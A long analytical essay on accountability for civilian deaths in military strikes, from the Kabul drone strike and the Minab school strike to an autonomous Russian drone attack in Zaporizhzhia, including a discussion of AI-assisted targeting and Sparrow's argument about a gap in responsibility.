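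Outside pressure was strong in both cases but came from different sources. After Kabul, it came mainly from journalists and some members of Congress, whose work forced the Pentagon to admit the mistake but did not lead to discipline. Israel faced pressure from several friendly governments whose citizens it had killed, and Israeli investigators briefed those governments' representatives on April 4, before the public announcement. Associated Press (2024) described the findings as an embarrassing admission for a country already under growing criticism.

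In the Gaza case, the pressure resulted largely from who the victims were, so two cases can't separate these explanations. Foreign pressure probably explains why the Israeli inquiry was fast and why the reprimands went as far up the chain of command as they did. The broken rules better explain why the major and the chief of staff lost their posts. Even together, foreign victims, pressure and broken rules did not lead to a criminal investigation.

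### The dispute over honest mistakes

Said's phrase "honest mistake" implies that nobody deserves blame. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that this excuses people whose ignorance was their own fault. We blame a driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message, even though the driver did not know the pedestrian was there. Similarly, a strike team that did not know about civilians may still be to blame if it did not try hard enough to find out.

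They then extend the argument from individuals to the organisation. A drone pilot sees only part of the intelligence and rarely chooses the target, so the pilot's belief may be sincere and reasonable. But the military decides how to divide information and whether to fix known weaknesses. The argument draws on Neta Crawford's idea of "systemic collateral damage", meaning accidents that recur predictably because of an organisation's rules and habits. Crawford observed that civilian deaths rose and fell when the United States changed its rules of engagement, which suggests that many of the deaths were avoidable.

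Talbert and Wolfendale propose a Principle of the Moral Equality of Non-combatants to decide how much care is enough. Under it, American planners should take at least as much care with foreign civilians as they would accept from an enemy whose operations endangered American civilians. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the United States fails this test because it leaves in place defects that regularly kill people. They conclude that "few if any" civilian deaths from drone strikes are honest mistakes of the kind that excuses those involved.

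The Kabul strike supports part of this argument. After Uruzgan, the Pentagon had good reason to expect failures when people watching the video could share their doubts only by typing. But Talbert and Wolfendale do not examine enough individual strikes to justify "few if any."

Their principle is also harder to apply clearly to the Kabul strike than they suggest. The strike cell was trying to protect Afghan evacuees as well as American troops, and a bomb at the airport had killed at least 170 Afghans three days earlier. Treating all civilians equally means taking great care over the children in Ahmadi's courtyard while also counting the people waiting at the airport.

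The main reply to Talbert and Wolfendale is that punishing mistakes discourages people from reporting them. Someone who expects to lose a career over a misread video has a reason to hide the error, which keeps the organisation from learning from it. U.S. Air Force safety boards promise witnesses confidentiality for this reason. Israel's system offers partial protection. Soldiers must cooperate with the fact-finding inquiry, but military police cannot use its report as evidence and must investigate afresh. However, the chief of the general staff used the convoy inquiry's findings to remove two officers almost immediately. Officers in the next inquiry may therefore be careful about what they admit, even though they may not fear prison.

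The Kabul strike shows that the absence of punishment doesn't guarantee public honesty. People involved in the strike learned of possible civilian deaths within minutes and analysts revised their assessment within hours, but generals went on defending it. ProPublica reported that critics of the civilian-harm programme the strike helped to prompt are concerned that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders' ability to adapt operations quickly. That concern gives no reason to think that witnesses would be less truthful.

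The concern about candour is most convincing for errors of perception, such as mistaking an object for a gun, and much weaker when an officer disregards a direction not to attack or skips a required check. The Israeli penalties roughly followed this distinction. The officers lost their posts, while no penalty was announced for the operator.

Talbert and Wolfendale's own remedy largely avoids the problem. They want the military to accept blame publicly as an institution, apologise to the families and change its practices, without necessarily naming a guilty person. They reject automatic legal liability for unintended civilian deaths because it would punish people who were not at fault. McKenzie's apology came close to what they propose, but the Pentagon then denied any negligence or poor leadership. It could have accepted blame for the weaknesses in its procedures without threatening any witness's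 career.

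## The 2026 Minab school strike and the loss of civilian-harm staff

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had admitted its mistake in Kabul after 19 days, but in mid-October 2026, more than seven months after the Minab strike, it still had not published its investigation. By the time of the strike, it had eliminated most of the civilian-harm posts it created after Kabul. Former staff argue that their work could have saved lives.

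### The strike and the death toll

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning in detail. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had belonged to the base until Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than ten years earlier. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. One father picked up his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Two young relatives had turned down a lift because their own father was on his way.

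The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit it. A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that planners load before launch, so nearly all the checking has to happen before anyone fires. The drone crews at Uruzgan and Kabul, by contrast, had hours of video in which they might have recognised a child.

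Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The table includes a figure from a letter by 25 senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, and an Iranian state media figure that Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Airwars is a London-based group that tracks civilian deaths in war.

| Who counted | Dead | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, final count (Crust News) | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
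| Airwars (Associated Press) | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |
| Iranian state media (Associated Press) | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media (Cohen) | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Senators' letter, citing press reports (Senator Schiff's office) | At least 175 | About 120 children |

The lower figures are more reliable. The prosecutor's final count is below the one state media gave and very close to the list of names that Airwars compiled separately, even though the prosecutor works for a government that used the deaths as propaganda. The figure of 168 children is probably a misreading of 168 deaths in total, since both detailed counts include only about 120 children.

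### An outdated entry in the target database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the official database of possible targets. According to a preliminary finding that The New York Times obtained and Crust News summarises, Central Command took the strike coordinates from an entry that still listed the school as part of the Guard base.

The entry was many years out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that satellite images from 2013 show one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. ProPublica cites investigations which found that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, so anyone who checked one could have learned more about the building than was in the military's official record.

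In 2019 an American analyst noticed that a supposed naval facility seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database, so the people developing targets never saw it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others, explains that such a gap could last because the target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

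Analysts reviewed the site several more times after 2019 and left the entry unchanged. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine's office complained that they kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target. The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence appeared, so the age of the imagery alone does not explain the mistake. The reviewers may have missed the fence, or trusted the database's label and barely studied the picture.

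Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that CNN's sources described another chance to stop the strike. The software that staff used to develop targets repeatedly displayed warnings that some of its information was old and needed checking. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", the sources said, because they did not want to delay the target lists much at the start of the war. The senators objected that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

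Central Command could also have asked for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind each target. It reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody outside the military knows whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. American forces reportedly hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, so a check that took one person an hour per target would have needed a large staff.

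Almost everything known about these steps comes from anonymous officials, and their early accounts differed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one person told The Washington Post the building had been listed as a factory, while another said there was an arms depot nearby. Later accounts describe a naval facility. The accounts agree that the military did not know it was aiming at a working school. A U.S. official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know either.

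### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is decision-support software that combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data on one map. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be military, and staff use the same screens to propose targets, rank them and match them with weapons. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone video.

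For the Iran war the system also included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to earlier reports that The Decoder summarises, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The war was reportedly the first in which the American military used AI for target selection on a large scale.

No published account establishes whether the school was among those suggestions. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error. An analysis in Just Security reported that investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted targeting system had contributed, though officials thought this unlikely. But according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that investigators, who had nearly finished their work, attributed the strike to overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated images.

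The October account deserves more weight because the investigators had finished their interviews by then, while the March officials were describing a preliminary inquiry less than two weeks after the strike. The two accounts may not conflict, however, because "overreliance" describes how people used the software, and people can trust a program too much even when it works correctly but its data are wrong. If Maven took its information about the site from the old database, it would have shown the school as a military building. Staff might then have assumed that a target which had passed through such an advanced system needed no further checking. That would be automation bias, but this explanation is an inference that only the unpublished report could confirm.

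Another, simpler reading of the investigation is that AI let planners produce targets faster than people could check them. In that case, every suggestion could have matched the official record, and the fault would lie in the decision to approve so many at once.

### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had studied civilian deaths for years without a standard way of preventing them. In 2015 the crew and commanders of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target. The gunship fired at the hospital for more than an hour, killing 42 people. Heavy civilian losses in Iraq and Syria followed in 2017. Jim Mattis, defence secretary in Trump's first term, ordered a review, which the Pentagon released in 2019. After the Kabul strike and a New York Times series on deaths from air strikes, Lloyd Austin approved a Civilian Harm Mitigation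 and Response plan in 2022.

ProPublica reports that the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to this work. About 30 worked at a new central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Others joined the headquarters that direct operations, beginning with Central Command, Africa Command and the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs secret counterterrorism missions.

Before an attack, the staff were to map "the civilian environment", meaning where people in the area lived, worked and gathered, and to check the no-strike list of protected sites. Afterwards they were to examine reports of civilian deaths, find out what had gone wrong and put the lessons into training. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who led the central office's assessments of civilian harm, praised Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, for ordering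 detailed reviews of past strikes that had killed civilians and changing procedures as a result. But the Stimson Center found that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders could not easily monitor some of the new policies.

Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025 and made "lethality" his priority. General Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command, and General C.Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were among the senior officers who had warned against gutting the civilian-harm offices, according to *Hegseth ignored military officials when he slashed offices*. By late February the programme was collapsing. The Pentagon put Bryant on leave in March after he criticised the cuts in newspapers, and he resigned in September.

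Former staff estimate that about 90 percent of the programme has gone, which would leave about 20 of the original 200 people. Most commands kept one adviser or none. Central Command cut its team from ten to one, though ProPublica reports that it refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. In August an official told The Intercept (2026) that the team was down to one person, so the extra help may have been temporary. The central office still exists because the Pentagon cannot close it without Congress, but Bryant says it has no mission or budget.

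These estimates come largely from people who lost their jobs, and the Pentagon has not published its own figures. But according to ScheerPost (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general also found in a May 13, 2026 report that the department had systematically failed to carry out the plan.

### Whether more staff would have caught the error

The best argument for the former staff's case is that the mistake was easy to find. They told ProPublica that under the old system they would have started mapping the area months before the war, when the military presumably began its planning. The school was already labelled on maps and had its own entrance and brightly painted murals. Someone assigned to look for schools near a Guard base would probably have found it. According to Bryant, the cuts also stopped the central office from updating the no-strike lists. If the school had been on a no-strike list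 with the right coordinates, a routine comparison with the target list should have exposed the error.

The programme's own history is less encouraging, because the database entry was already wrong when the programme began and nobody had corrected it by the time of Hegseth's cuts, more than two years later. Bryant himself says that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there in 2024. A U.S. official told Cohen that the failures behind the strike "went back years" and involved several layers of mistakes. The staff may have had little reason to study Minab in 2023, since their first teams worked with commands fighting militants elsewhere. In that case, finding the error would have required both a warning that war was coming and access to the plans.

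They would also have needed time. Suppose planners gave the team a list of 1,000 targets four weeks before the war. Over 20 eight-hour working days, ten people would have 1,600 hours, or about an hour and a half per target. One person would have less than ten minutes per target, which is enough to look for a school on a map but not to compare several years of satellite images or investigate a doubtful case. So the cut mattered less for an obvious mistake like the one at Minab than it would for one that is harder to catch, such as striking a house that a family had recently moved into.

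Analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists already check planned strikes, and critics of the programme argued that this process and the law of war already protected civilians. At Minab, however, these checks probably all depended on the same wrong entry in the target database. A lawyer who believes that a building is a naval facility has no reason to object to the strike, and a specialist who thinks no civilians are inside will not count any. The matching reports from two Patriot batteries in 2003 had the same weakness. A second check helps most when the people doing it use different information. Civilian-harm staff would have provided such a check if they had started from public maps and local life, but they would have added little by consulting the target database again.

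Commanders might still have ignored civilian-harm staff, as they reportedly ignored the software's warnings. But a general notice that data are old is much easier to dismiss than a colleague's statement that a particular building is a school. To approve the strike after hearing that, a commander would have to reject the colleague's statement or knowingly attack children.

Software might have done the same job. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for a person to examine, The Decoder reports. This check would have needed few resources and would probably have flagged the Minab school. But it would have added another warning, and someone would have needed the time and authority to act on it.

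More staff would therefore have improved the chances of catching the error, perhaps greatly, but the cuts did not cause it. The cuts' effect on what happened after the strike is clearer. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, told senators that the command had one active civilian-casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions. A group that verifies deaths in Iran had counted more than 1,200 civilians killed by American and Israeli strikes in the war's opening days alone. Officials told The Intercept that Central Command's remaining civilian-harm specialist had not yet finished the cases from Yemen, and that hundreds of cases from Iran could follow.

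### The unpublished investigation

The military knew fairly soon what had happened. One of CNN's sources said officials understood the cause "within days", and Reuters reported on March 5 that an internal inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two days after that report, President Trump told reporters that the attack "was done by Iran". Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. On March 8 the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

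The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which officials expected to include planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). On March 10 a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, Amnesty International USA noted. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command but has not named the general. The general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it for further review. This weakened the general's independence, because the command that had carried out the strike now controlled when to pass on the findings. McKenzie had also helped review his own command's strike in Kabul.

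On May 19 Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June a reporter asked Trump whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, and he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reported at the time that the Pentagon might classify the findings. Within weeks Trump again said he did not think American forces were responsible.

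Cohen reported in July that the military had also skipped a standard intelligence review. After a notable strike, staff normally assess the damage in three stages. They first establish whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did, which took them less than a week for the Minab strike. In the third stage, DIA analysts study all the relevant images and intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A U.S. official said that the formal investigation replaced it and that the two could not run together, but one of CNN's sources said they could.

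The sources suspected a political motive. In 2025 the DIA did the same kind of review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Hegseth later fired the agency's director. No document shows that this explains the decision on Minab, but because the firing followed the review, analysts have reason to fear the consequences of an unwelcome finding.

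Whatever the motive for the secrecy, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had told the investigators. Other commanders, who were still attacking Iran, might have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

Congress tried to force the report out. In June the Senate's draft defence bill threatened to withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). On July 13 the 25 senators asked for four things within a week:

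- the complete, unredacted investigation
- an unclassified version for the public
- a plan to prevent another such strike
- a briefing for Congress

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also told the Associated Press that Congress had received too little information. Kaine separately asked how an analyst could formally report doubts about a target and what had to happen once an analyst had done so. The answers would help show whether the 2019 analyst neglected a duty or had nowhere better to send the warning.

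In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It described the school as "clearly identifiable" and considered the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's evidence. A prosecutor would also need to show what particular people knew. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued more narrowly that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions because it used outdated intelligence. That duty applies even when nobody intends to kill civilians, so this argument is easier to support with public evidence.

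Bloomberg reported on October 15 that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News. The elections have passed, but there is no confirmed account of the report's release or of any discipline over the strike.

### Who was to blame

Of the possible causes of the strike, AI has the weakest evidence so far. The incorrect entry predates Maven, and the military has attacked the wrong building before without such software, as it did at Kunduz. If the investigation found that people relied too much on AI, responsibility would lie mostly with those who decided how much to trust it and how many targets to approve.

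Analysts had more opportunities to prevent the strike. One noticed the school, and others apparently reviewed the site without correcting the record. But the military had long neglected this work. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The DIA also ran an old database that did not receive information from other systems. DIA leaders, the Pentagon officials responsible for replacing the database and several administrations share the blame for that.

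If CNN's account is right, the commanders who bypassed the warnings would bear the most direct responsibility, because they had a specific reason to doubt the data and the authority to wait. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to check its intelligence. But the published accounts do not establish how many targets carried the same warning. If most did, commanders may have treated it as routine, and rechecking them all could have delayed much of the opening attack. It is also unclear where CNN's sources worked. The DIA and Central Command each have an interest in blaming the other, which is another reason to publish the evidence.

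Political leaders chose to start the war and to fight it at this pace. Against senior officers' advice, Hegseth also removed people whose job was to ask the question that nobody answered in time. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That overstates their effect, given how long the entry had been wrong. But Hegseth knew, or should have known, that he was removing a safeguard, and he did not replace it with anything comparable before the war. He also oversees the department that will decide when to publish the findings and whether anyone should be punished.

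## Zaporizhzhia 2026: a drone with no link to an operator

On July 6, 2026, Russian forces sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, to find something there to attack. They apparently left the last part of choosing the target to software, whereas at Minab people chose the building and a missile flew to it. Once the drone was in the air, nobody could see through its camera or call it off. It exploded beside the station and killed three people.

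### The attack and the wreckage

The drone was a Molniya, a small attack aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. It hit a petrol station in the morning and damaged cars there. That evening Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

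The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined wreckage from several Molniyas that struck the city. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained the Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars to builders of robots and similar machines. One of these computers was unencrypted, and it held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object that the software could recognise and attack.

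The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. Some drones in this war are steered through a thin trailing optical fibre instead, but Meduza mentions no fibre in the wreckage. This evidence doesn't prove that software chose the target. A cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link, and the terrain images could have kept the drone on its programmed course.

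The recognition code is the most direct evidence of autonomous targeting. Developers train such software by showing it many pictures of one kind of object until it can recognise new examples, as Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* explains using photographs of tanks. In this case they had reportedly trained it to find propane tanks. Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was to find a propane tank and steer into it. The drone failed to clear a building near the station and exploded close to people who were sheltering.

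### What remains inferred

It is unclear whether the readable computer came from the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials said it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but The Insider attributes the recovered modules to other drones. Officials showed reporters two largely intact Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the newspaper published no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but that does not authenticate the code.

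Nobody has published a record of the drone's last seconds either. The software may have already selected a tank when the drone hit the building, or it may still have been searching. The three people killed were not the target, though the headline *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) could be read that way. They died when the drone missed whatever it was looking for.

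Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who want to embarrass Russia and stop it from obtaining foreign chips. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack. But part of the Ukrainian account predates the deaths. On July 1, BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had hit a site in Ukraine. Two days later Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. He warned that drone detectors would no longer help (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Many detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so people below get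 less warning of a drone without a link.

There is therefore strong evidence that no person controlled the drone at the end, and fairly strong evidence that it carried software for choosing a target. The claim that the software chose the target on this flight is an inference.

### The test near Bakhmut and the claims to be first

A month before the attack, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who runs a company called Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. SOFX reports that ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, flew several kilometres to a chosen area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". The drones sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Crews later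 flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia. It depends on Kokhanovskyy's account alone, and nobody watched the attack. Other weapons were also used on that front, so the crews who found the bodies may have misjudged what killed the soldiers. The date is uncertain too. Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the best-known one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. He also has a commercial interest, because he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). However, those rules now forbid drones from making the final choice of a human target on their own, which gave him some reason to keep quiet about the test.

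The competing claims about which attack came first are mostly about different things. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) similarly limits its claim to deaths that Russia inflicted. Neither claim conflicts with an earlier Ukrainian attack on soldiers. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) has a title that is harder to defend if Kokhanovskyy told the truth. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link, against retreating fighters in 2020, but it did not establish that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. Bakhmut is therefore probably the first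 known case with reported deaths, and Zaporizhzhia the first with civilian deaths.

The Bakhmut drones' operators also gave them more freedom, assigning them an area and letting them attack anything they recognised there, while the Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly limited to one petrol station and one kind of object. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country had since tested software that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

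### The people behind the drone

Russian forces hit petrol stations in both the Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv regions on the same morning (Костенко, 2026, *Окупанти зрання атакували АЗС у Запоріжжі та Харкові, є постраждалі*). Three days later they hit another in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three (Костенко, 2026, *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). It is unclear which of these attacks used autonomous drones, but the pattern looks like a human policy of attacking petrol stations. Whoever set it could easily foresee that drivers and staff would be there, and had full control over whether to attack them.

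The developers who trained the software could foresee that it would sometimes mistake one object for another or fail to detect a wall. They could have tested it longer or programmed it to turn away when its confidence was low, but they did not control where the army sent it. Some developers of such software may not belong to an army. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes Russian freelancers who used Claude to work on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Nobody has linked them to the Zaporizhzhia drone. A freelancer in that position would know that the drones were built to attack, but might not know which city they would be sent to.

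The planner who chose the station and the route probably had the most control over who would be nearby. A planner can find the buildings around a city station on a map or in satellite images. The planner could also have picked an hour when the station was closed or quiet.

The officer who presumably approved the mission could not have known that the drone would hit that particular building, but should have known that nobody could correct it if something went wrong. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so two months of results may have been available. The officer either chose to remain ignorant by not asking for them or may have known quite precisely how often the drones went astray.

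The launch crew had the least influence. They may not have known what the software would look for, though they must have noticed that the drone had no antenna. They could have refused or delayed the launch, but doing so in the Russian army would have put them at considerable personal risk.

No public account names any of these people. The operator's job no longer exists. Patriot crews could at least watch the machine and try to stop it, but nobody watches a Molniya in flight. As with the Tomahawks at Minab, all checking has to happen before launch, though the Molniya's planners apparently left the exact point of impact to software.

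### Criminal responsibility

Russia has not joined the International Criminal Court, but Ukraine became a member in January 2025, so the court can try Russians for war crimes committed in Ukraine. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, on charges that included directing attacks at civilian objects. The four could be charged without having personally controlled a missile, so the absence of a pilot in Zaporizhzhia would not by itself prevent a similar case.

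Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks this requirement fits autonomous drones badly. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), he asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and answers that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim."

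That is a serious obstacle to charging anyone with deliberately attacking the three people. It matters less for the separate crime of deliberately attacking a civilian object, which does not require proof that anyone chose a victim. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused meant to attack the petrol station and knew the facts that made it civilian. If Ukrainian investigators are right, the operators chose that station.

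Russia might reply that the station supplied fuel to Ukrainian forces, which could make it a lawful target. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the attackers knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. That would be much harder, especially without the planner's records.

Recklessness would describe the approving officer's state of mind better than intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. But judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required near certainty about the result.

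Suppose, as an invented example, that one drone in ten misses its target and explodes somewhere else, and that the errors are independent. The officer who approves a single launch knows of a 10 percent risk. In a group of six, the chance that at least one drone goes astray is 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶), and in a campaign of 100 launches it is above 99.99 percent. The officer running the campaign therefore knows that some drones will go astray, but cannot say which. Criminal courts usually judge attacks one at a time, so the officer most certain that the weapon will sometimes miss can still deny knowing that it would miss on July 6.

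Command responsibility would apply if a planner unlawfully targeted a petrol station and a superior did nothing about it. Repeated attacks on petrol stations would make it difficult for the superior to claim not to have known. But if everyone had aimed at a lawful target with reasonable care and the software had failed, the superior would have had no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish.

Bakhmut raises a different legal problem, since killing enemy soldiers in battle is normally lawful. But medics are protected, as are soldiers who are trying to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone that kills everything it detects cannot spare them unless its software can recognise them, and Kokhanovskyy described no such ability. Whoever set the search area had to be confident that it would contain only lawful targets throughout the search. There is no evidence that the two soldiers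 were protected, but nobody was watching who could have noticed if they were.

### The Russian state's responsibility

Both Russia and Ukraine have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes a country at war responsible for everything its armed forces do. Russian forces launched the drone, so Russia is responsible for the attack even though software made the final choice. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Because the Russian forces had no link to the drone, they had to make these checks before launch and could not cancel the attack if people arrived afterwards.

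The main difficulty is enforcement. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a complaint about the attack because Russia has not been bound by the European Convention on Human Rights since 2022. Relatives can file a claim with a register of war damage that the Council of Europe created in 2023, but the register does not pay compensation.

### Sparrow's case for a responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this even to enemies, because killing people when no one will answer for it treats their lives as worthless.

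Sparrow then imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The AI has learned from experience and attacks for reasons nobody gave it, not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for fighters. He considers three candidates for blame.

The first candidate for blame is the programmer. If the programmers warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. More fundamentally, a machine that learns and decides for itself will do things its makers did not intend or predict. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for everything their adult children do.

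An army might instead hold the commander responsible, as it does when artillery shells land in the wrong place. But the commander's orders determine where an artillery gun points. The more a weapon selects its own targets, the less those orders determine whom it kills, and at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair.

The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be so much like a person that sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put someone in danger.

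Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because nobody could be held responsible for some of the deaths they cause.

Sparrow is careful about what counts as autonomous, which limits how well his argument fits Zaporizhzhia. His aircraft forms its own reasons for killing. The Molniya apparently looked for objects its developers had chosen, at a place its operators had chosen. The deaths also resulted from its failure to fly around a building, not from a decision to attack people. It seems closer to a badly aimed shell than to a disobedient soldier. The Bakhmut drones had a wider choice of victims, but only because people had decided that anyone in the area could be killed.

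### Replies to Sparrow

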